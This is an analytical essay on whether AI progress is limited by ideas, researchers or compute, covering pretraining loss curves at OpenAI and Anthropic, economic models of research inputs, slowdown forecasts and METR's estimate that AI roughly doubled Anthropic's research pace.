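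Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold, in two tenfold steps, while its total compute only doubles, from 101 units to 200. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The comment estimates that letting reinforcement learning catch up with pretraining would bring progress forward by less than a year in the long run. It suggests that this catching up was almost complete by the time of Grok 4 and possibly GPT-5, in mid-2025.

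Later data from open-weight models (models that anyone can download) count against a quick end. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured how well each one's pretrained base predicted text and then fitted

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with equally good bases, was 6.9 ECI points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress didn't depend on better text prediction.

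Improvements outside pretraining thus continued for at least a year and a half after reasoning models appeared. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Makers of open-weight models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, so their post-training could improve faster than that of the leading models.

### How far to trust the loss curves

A change of tokenizer could create a false plateau. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use one tokenizer and GPT-4o uses another, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if the same text is split into fewer tokens. For example, a passage of 250 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token has a total loss of 225. If a new tokenizer needs only 240 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the loss per token becomes 225 / 240 ≈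 0.94. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore have not shown up in the curve, though this wouldn't explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3.

The test text is also a problem, because it was only a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, because recent models are trained with more emphasis on code and would predict it better even if they had improved less elsewhere. The same bias could make the flat years look worse than they were, if OpenAI's models were then improving on other kinds of text.

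Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures rose and fell together, and his main result hardly changed whichever one he used. This indirectly weakens the objection for open-weight models, but he could not run OpenAI's models, and a company that trains heavily on code could be an exception.

Losses can also change because a developer alters what it trains a model to do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, mention training a model to predict several tokens at once. They also give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. They are worried about companies gaming a future limit on loss. No such limit existed from 2023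 to 2025, so companies are unlikely to have deliberately distorted the figures from those years.

### Anthropic's record as a second opinion

The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, but Faisal reports that Kaplan considers the shapes of their loss curves comparable. If pretraining had reached a general limit, both curves should flatten.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
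|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss curve became less steep but didn't flatten in the same way. The plateau at 0.279 covers three versions of one mid-sized product over eight months. Over the full year from mid-2024 to mid-2025, loss fell by roughly 0.012, at less than half the rate of the preceding 15 months.

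Among released models, the curve drops less sharply in 2026 than 机器之心 describes. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and then by 0.013 in total from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 came out in September, as 机器之心 has it, the later rate was about 0.031 a year, roughly 50% faster than before. If it came out in November, when Anthropic announced it, the rate was only 0.022. Loss appears to fall faster still when unreleased models are included, but comparing them with released ones exaggerates the rate, since older models also existed inside the company before their release dates.

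The long stall was therefore mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic may have kept improving partly because it started further behind and still had known methods to adopt, so its progress doesn't prove that new ideas were plentiful. But that progress is hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining had reached a limit for everyone.

### Whether ideas were the scarce input

The renewed fall in OpenAI's loss could mean that hardware had been the constraint. Data center campuses big enough for much larger training runs were due to be finished in 2026. If larger runs explain the fall, OpenAI had been waiting for enough chips at a single site, which is the opposite of Sutskever's diagnosis.

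A rough calculation suggests that bigger training runs alone weren't enough to produce the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If loss follows a single power law, the logarithm of the increase in compute is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the losses. That second logarithm is ln(0.904 / 0.876) ≈ 0.031 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 and ln(0.904 / 0.761) ≈ 0.172 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 5.5 times as much. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed 10^5.5, or about 300,000, times as much. Even if GPT-4.5 used only three times as much, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed about 400 times as much.

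OpenAI can't have increased its training compute 300,000-fold in two and a half years. Even a 400-fold increase would far exceed the growth of its whole stock of chips up to the end of 2025. Better methods and data probably explain much of the improvement, unless heavier training on code does. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 FLOP is also evidence of better methods. Publishing the training compute behind each point on the two companies' curves would settle the question, but neither has done so. Raschka has asked to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute.

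If methods and data explain the fall, OpenAI lacked them, or hadn't yet used them, between 2023 and 2025. In that narrow sense Sutskever was right, and hardware got ahead of pretraining research at the company with the most hardware. But the shortage may have had more to do with a lack of attention than a lack of possible ideas. Raschka, who had argued all along that pretraining was still improving, thinks it was just boring, while reinforcement learning got most of the interest. Focusing on reinforcement learning was sensible, given how much more it yielded.

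The published losses support the claim that OpenAI's pretraining made little progress for almost three years, but not the claim that larger training runs had stopped improving models. The scores of o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradict the claim that nothing else made up for the slow progress in pretraining. This evidence doesn't test Sutskever's deeper complaint that models generalise far worse than people, because neither loss on held-out code nor an average of benchmark scores measures how well a model performs on problems unlike those it was trained on.

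## How researchers and experiment hardware combine to produce progress

A shortage of ideas is hard to distinguish from a shortage of chips because AI companies need both at nearly every stage of research. The speedup from extra chips depends on how easily chips can replace research labor. The best-known attempt to measure this produced two opposite answers.

### From an idea to a better model

A new training method typically goes through five steps before customers benefit from it.

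| Step | Work for researchers | Work for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an idea | Studying earlier results and a model's weaknesses | Almost none |
| Writing the code | Programming and debugging | Short test runs |
| Small experiments | Choosing comparisons and interpreting them | Many cheap runs |
| Larger confirming runs | Deciding which ideas deserve the cost | A few expensive runs |
| Adoption | Combining the method with other changes | The full training run |

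Research relies more on chips and less on people as ideas move from early tests to large runs. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas in runs of 10^20 FLOP each, retests the best ten at 10^22 each and confirms the best two at 10^24 each. The two confirming runs take about 95% of the compute, although researchers did most of their thinking and programming before those runs began.

Skipping the large runs is risky because some methods only work in big models. Epoch AI gives the examples of training on human ratings and training models to reason. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Confirming runs also need more compute as models grow. If the company's finished models take ten times as much compute and it enlarges every test to match, trying the same 100 ideas also takes ten times as much.

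### The standard formula

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for whole economies. A version for AI is

growth rate of A = c × L^α × K^β × A^−φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labor, K is R&D compute and c is a constant. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the speed of research responds to labor and compute, respectively. If α is 0.55, doubling the labor makes research 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. When φ is above zero, the final term slows growth as efficiency rises. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

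Ideas seem to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 research by Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. Studies of software and AI suggest the same pattern.

For the exponents, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. If a company's research labor grows 1.5× a year and its R&D compute 4×, its combined research input grows

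1.5^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 1.25 × 1.87 ≈ 2.3× a year

If compute stays flat, only the 1.25× remains. The compute figure is close to recent growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. The labor figure is modest compared with growth in total staff at the leading developers, which was 2× to 3× a year from 2023 to 2025 according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, though many of those people don't do research.

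Efficiency grows at a steady rate when inputs rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If inputs growing 2.3× a year have sustained the sixfold annual efficiency growth that Ho and colleagues estimated, then 6^φ ≈ 2.3 and φ is about 0.47. If inputs grew only 1.25× a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 1.25^(1/0.47), or about 1.6× a year.

Greenblatt chose his exponents by judgment, and he considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for either input. The table shows how much the choice matters. In each row, φ is recalculated so that efficiency initially grows 6× a year.

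| Exponents (labor, compute) | Input growth, compute growing 4× | Input growth, compute flat | Eventual efficiency growth, compute flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.0× | 1.33× | 2.1× |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.3× | 1.25× | 1.6× |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 3.0× | 1.13× | 1.2× |

Much of the slowdown would come early. With Greenblatt's exponents, efficiency growth would fall from 6× a year to about 3.2× after one year of flat compute and 2.4× after two. These figures don't account for scale-dependent methods, which would also stop gaining efficiency if training runs stopped growing.

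Doubling the speed of research by increasing only one input takes about 3.5 times the labor or 4.7 times the compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labor and compute equal exponents, so the required increase in labor is the square of the desired speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues on this basis that METR attributes too much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself.

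### When extra chips stop helping

Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra chips always help, by the same percentage for every doubling. He warns that it may fail once an input changes by more than about 30×, which compute growing 4× a year does in two and a half years. A more general formula lets the elasticity of substitution, σ, vary:

research input = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

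Here γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes like Greenblatt's. The table shows what happens when a company keeps quadrupling its compute without adding labor, if the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1.

| Compute | Research input, σ = 0.5 | Research input, σ = 1 | Research input, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 4 | 6.25 |
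| 64 | 1.97 | 8 | 20.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 and with a fixed number of researchers, the first quadrupling of compute raises research input by 60% and the third by only 5%. Adding researchers raises the limit that research input approaches as compute grows. If labor grows 1.5× a year while compute grows 4×, research input grows 2.2× in the first year, 1.8× in the second and 1.6× in the third, and its growth then slows toward 1.5× a year.

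Hardware outpaces research when σ is below 1 and compute grows faster than labor. Research input then eventually grows only as fast as labor, and almost all the further compute adds nothing to research. When σ equals 1, both inputs keep contributing in constant proportions. When σ is above 1, the faster-growing input eventually dominates, so slower growth in labor doesn't prevent additional compute from contributing to research.

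If σ is slightly below 1, research input can grow a lot before the ceiling matters. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, considers a company with unlimited research labor but a fixed stock of chips. With ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), its research speeds up at most about 30-fold. If labor and compute have equal weights, the ceiling is about the same in the reverse case, with unlimited compute and fixed labor. Quadrupling compute three times would then raise research input 5.3-fold, compared with 8-fold if σ were 1.

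Compute can also supply some research labor by running AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. In a model of this kind with σ = 0.5, unlimited compute makes research at most 4 times as fast as people working alone if half the tasks need people. If only a tenth of the tasks need people, the limit is 100 times. The paper deliberately leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could lower these limits.

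### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded to cheaper computation. If compute substitutes easily for people, a company should buy much more of it per researcher when its price falls relative to wages. In their model,

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

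where w is the wage and r is the price of computation. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A company would then use about 3 times as much compute per researcher if σ is 0.5, and 100 times as much if σ is 2.

One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was σ = 2.58, which suggested that one could easily substitute for the other.

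They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. A company with 10^25 FLOP for research can do ten runs of 10^24 FLOP but only one of 10^25. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments combine in fixed proportions.

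The answer reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computation became much cheaper, but frontier-size runs grew so quickly that the cost of each one rose faster than wages. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That growing share is a sign that compute can substitute for researchers if compute was getting cheaper, but it suggests that companies can't do without compute if it was getting more expensive.

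The split between the two versions survived most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu tried.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is below the crucial value of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error. So even the raw-compute version doesn't firmly establish that chips and people are substitutes.

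The weakest part of the analysis is its data on research compute. Companies don't publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, or nine times as much as the final training runs.

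Using the wrong value for the ratio would do little harm if the ratio really were constant. But assuming it is constant means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changes in the data. The regression also controls for training compute, so only the number of employees is left to vary with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

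Compute per researcher has risen by orders of magnitude without progress stalling, which is a reason to doubt that the elasticity for raw compute is very low. This argument is much weaker for frontier-size experiments, because each experiment has grown too. Whitfill and Wu argue that better algorithms don't reduce the raw compute needed for experiments that keep up with the frontier, because algorithms that let the same chips do more useful experiments also make the frontier models more capable.

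I find the frontier-size version more informative about the present hardware boom, despite its worse data.

If a company's compute and its largest training run both grow 4× a year, it can run no more frontier-size experiments than before, and its researchers may be short of chips even as it adds data centers. If compute grows 4× but the largest run grows only 2×, the number of such experiments doubles. The modest size of most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs suggests that its researchers have been able to run more frontier-size experiments than outsiders assumed.

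### What better evidence would look like

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data. To illustrate the problem, they compare OpenAI's research inputs with efficiency gains from 2022 to 2025. They estimate that compute grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×. To combine these, they weight each input by its share of research spending, on the theory that a company spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They guess that compute accounts for two-thirds of spending, which gives combined input growth of about 3.2× a year.

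Efficiency growth is estimated at about 3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 0.95 times the growth in OpenAI's inputs, so efficiency grew almost as fast as the inputs. If efficiency grew 6× a year, the ratio would be about 1.6. The comparison leaves out academic research, from which OpenAI borrows ideas. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the ratio.

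Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. They also want tests of how well methods that succeed in small runs carry over to large ones. If most methods carry over, researchers need fewer large experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. They concede that tests at the frontier need frontier amounts of compute, which few organisations have. One commenter doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks.

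As cheaper options, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could run the experiment with AI agents instead of people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, questions about doubling may not reveal much about σ. With equal weights, doubling one input raises research input by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and few managers could reliably tell these apart. The survey would work better if it asked about larger changes, since a tenfold increase in one input would multiply research input by 3.2 if σ is 1 and by 1.8 if σ is 0.5.

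### Why researchers can't all work at once

In practice, making researchers faster helps much more than hiring more of them, but the formulas treat ten times the speed and ten times the headcount as equivalent. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to employees who do everything faster, and he considers an equal increase in headcount much less useful. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't match a tenfold increase in its researchers' speed by hiring any number of people. If the 1.5× growth in labor in the earlier example comes from hiring, it therefore contributes less than 1.25×.

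Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is also a limit to how much research a company can usefully do at one time. Standard models have no such limit, so they allow progress at any speed, given enough inputs. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

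More chips don't necessarily shorten a project when each experiment depends on the results of the last. Suppose a method needs five successive rounds of tests, each lasting two weeks, for a total of ten weeks. With four times the chips, a company can test four variants in every round or run four projects at once, but it can't finish a project in two and a half weeks unless the individual runs also get faster.

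People and AI agents must also avoid duplicating one another's work, share what they learn and combine their results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Trammell proposes that useful research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or this technology.

Trammell thinks raw inputs have usually been the scarcer of the two, so this limit probably doesn't explain past slowdowns. The limit could matter much more if AI systems multiply the number of researchers. Copies of an AI system can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which might bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But they also tend to share blind spots, so a thousand copies may explore fewer directions than a thousand people.

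Hardly anyone has measured how quickly this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### Forecasts if compute growth slows

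*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing hardware would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a human. At 50% reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

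The main model assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a surge in which AI systems speed up research without more chips. Since time horizons and R&D compute had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, time horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven.

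The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI agents that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If each doubling takes seven months longer, a milestone four doublings past the start of the slowdown comes a little over two years late, and one twelve doublings past it comes seven years late.

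Two variations test the assumptions:

- When research also depends on labor, and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation appears to give labor the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute. With the weights reversed, hiring would offset even less of the slowdown.
- When each increase in compute adds less than the one before, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

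As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model predicts. But two families are limited evidence, and the gains slowed somewhat in the largest models. Strict proportionality also fits poorly with the faster capability gains since 2024, because OpenAI's R&D compute did not start growing comparably faster.

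Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a different forecast by assuming that AI systems take over AI research completely. It gives a probability of about 60% that this would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. The disagreement is largely about σ. If abundant AI labor can make up for scarce experiments, a hardware slowdown matters far less than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

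Companies would also have some choice about whether a slowdown affects training runs or experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that they could keep enlarging their training runs 5× a year for another year or two by giving those runs a bigger share of their compute, which would leave a smaller share for experiments. Suppose a company has 100 units of R&D compute, uses 10 for its largest training run, and expands its total by 2.2× a year.

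| Year | Total R&D compute | Largest training run | Left for experiments | Frontier-size experiments it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 1 | 220 | 50 | 170 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 484 | 250 | 234 | 0.9 |

After two years, the company has 2.6 times as much compute for experiments as it started with, but not enough for even one experiment the size of its largest model.

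## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts like these assume that research labor grows slowly, mainly through hiring. AI systems that write code and run experiments could make it grow much faster. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

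### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and Anthropic employees' use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

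METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold details that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful figures for comparing research with hardware.

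METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### A doubling on benchmarks

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by dating the unreleased models to when most Anthropic employees could use them. According to METR's report, quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025".

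| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the wider range comes from assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty in the benchmarks, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter more as models approach the top of a benchmark. Going from 90% to 95% is a small improvement if the remaining tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

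The earlier rate is uncertain too. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would inflate the estimated acceleration. If its normal pace was 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9× to about 1.5×.

A single jump could also look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the released models alone could show one step up at Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and an otherwise unchanged trend. That reading is harder to defend with the newer internal models included, because adding them raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier published figure of about 1.7× to 1.9×.

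Anthropic's own analysis reached a similar answer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of its leading indicators. METR thinks the public version understated the acceleration, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR worked from Anthropic's data, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for a large effect.

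### Why METR credits AI

Faster progress has to come from faster growth in training compute or from better methods, including data and post-training. METR is confident that it didn't come from training compute. But methods can improve faster for many reasons besides AI assistance.

The industry has already had one such acceleration. Epoch AI measured a near-doubling of pace in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, and AI-assisted research probably didn't cause it. A single productive idea can therefore nearly double the pace for a while. METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, falls almost entirely within that faster period.

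METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If that guess is right, then without AI, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, and most of the reasons for it are redacted. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much to credit AI. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

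For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, estimates the size of this effect in three steps.

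The first step is from overall progress to methods. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better methods had to supply all of the extra growth. If methods used to supply a share *s* of progress on a logarithmic scale, doubling the total requires methods to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if methods supplied half of the earlier progress and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

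Because Cotra weights labor and compute equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in speed, so speeding up progress on methods by 2× to 3× requires a 4× to 9× gain in labor.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labor, and Cotra guesses that the gain must by now be about 10×. A gain that large is like every researcher being able to think, read, talk and type ten times as fast.

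The last step depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the faster pace. The table shows this using the formula from the previous section, with Greenblatt's exponents and research inputs that normally grow 2.3× a year. It assumes that methods improve 2.5 times as fast as before and that R&D compute stays on its old trend.

| Time at the faster pace | Gain in research labor needed to sustain it |
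|---|---|
| None yet | 5× |
| 4 months | 11× |
| 12 months | 51× |

Cotra's 10× corresponds to about four months. But AECI scores have been rising at the faster rate for a year, and nobody at Anthropic has reported anything like a fiftyfold gain. The difference may be due to other causes, which METR thinks mattered more in late 2025. Research inputs other than labor may also have grown faster than usual.

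### How much credit belongs to the chips

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. It didn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute, most of which goes to experiments rather than finished models. Tadepalli argues that this kind of growth is just what one should expect, and that it lowers AI's share of the credit to less than half:

1. Research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula.
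2. Suppose AI makes researchers *k* times as productive. More ideas are now waiting for a test, so each additional chip is worth more. In the formula, its value is proportional to (labor / compute)^0.55.
3. If chips cost no more than before, the company should keep adding them until labor and compute are back in their old ratio. That takes *k* times as much R&D compute.
4. Research then runs k^0.55 × k^0.45 = *k* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in labor accounts for 55% of this and the added compute for 45%.
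5. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, and leaves 20% for other causes.

A fourfold increase in researchers' productivity, for example, makes research 2.1 times as fast if compute stays the same and 4 times as fast if compute also quadruples.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

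The third step is the most doubtful, because each additional chip probably costs a company more than the last. Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers. The table shows the recalculated split if researchers become ten times as productive and other causes still account for 20% of the total.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip with each doubling of R&D compute | Growth in R&D compute | AI's share of the gain it splits with compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
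|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5× | 3.1× | 72% | 57% |
| 2× | 2.3× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5× | 2.0× | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5× with every doubling, which matches the third column of the last row. But a much smaller rise would give AI more than half of the total, so the headline claim of "less than half" is fragile. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in 2026, which is far less than 2.5× per doubling but doesn't include the cost of turning customers away.

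AI's share of the credit would also be larger if Anthropic had been slow to move chips into research. For that share to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, since such companies constantly think about where compute goes. METR's figure could also be right if labor mattered far more than compute, with weights of about 90 to 10. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the opposite, because AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. And if labor and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, AI's share stays under 75% even when the cost of chips quadruples with each doubling.

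Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company hasn't published enough data to check the inference. Its spending is at least consistent with it. Anthropic's reported cloud bill grew 2.7× in 2025, and its annualized spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was almost six times the 2025 bill. But that spending includes chips for serving a quickly growing number of customers, and it also reflects the higher prices.

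The disagreement with METR may be partly about how to assign credit. If AI hadn't made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had less use for extra experiment compute, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole chain of effects. But separating AI's contribution from that of compute still matters for predicting what happens when hardware growth slows. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration would then disappear, and limits on R&D compute would slow AI progress more than you would expect from METR's 80%.

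### What staff report and what their work records show

Anthropic's own figures on AI assistance are striking, but none of them measures how much faster research is going.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI (median of 130) | March 2026 | About 4× |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | 8× |
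| Staff estimates of how much faster the best internal model makes their work (average) | October 2026 | About 12× |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February |

The code figure is the easiest to discount. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most complex, open-ended engineering problems in May 2026. But engineering is only part of research, and faster programmers still have to wait for experiments to finish.

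Cotra observes that the 12× figure from the October polls fits surprisingly well with the tenfold labor gain calculated above. This is weak support, because the polls were informal emoji votes on Slack and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The polls also don't show that productivity tripled between March and October, since they asked different questions of different people.

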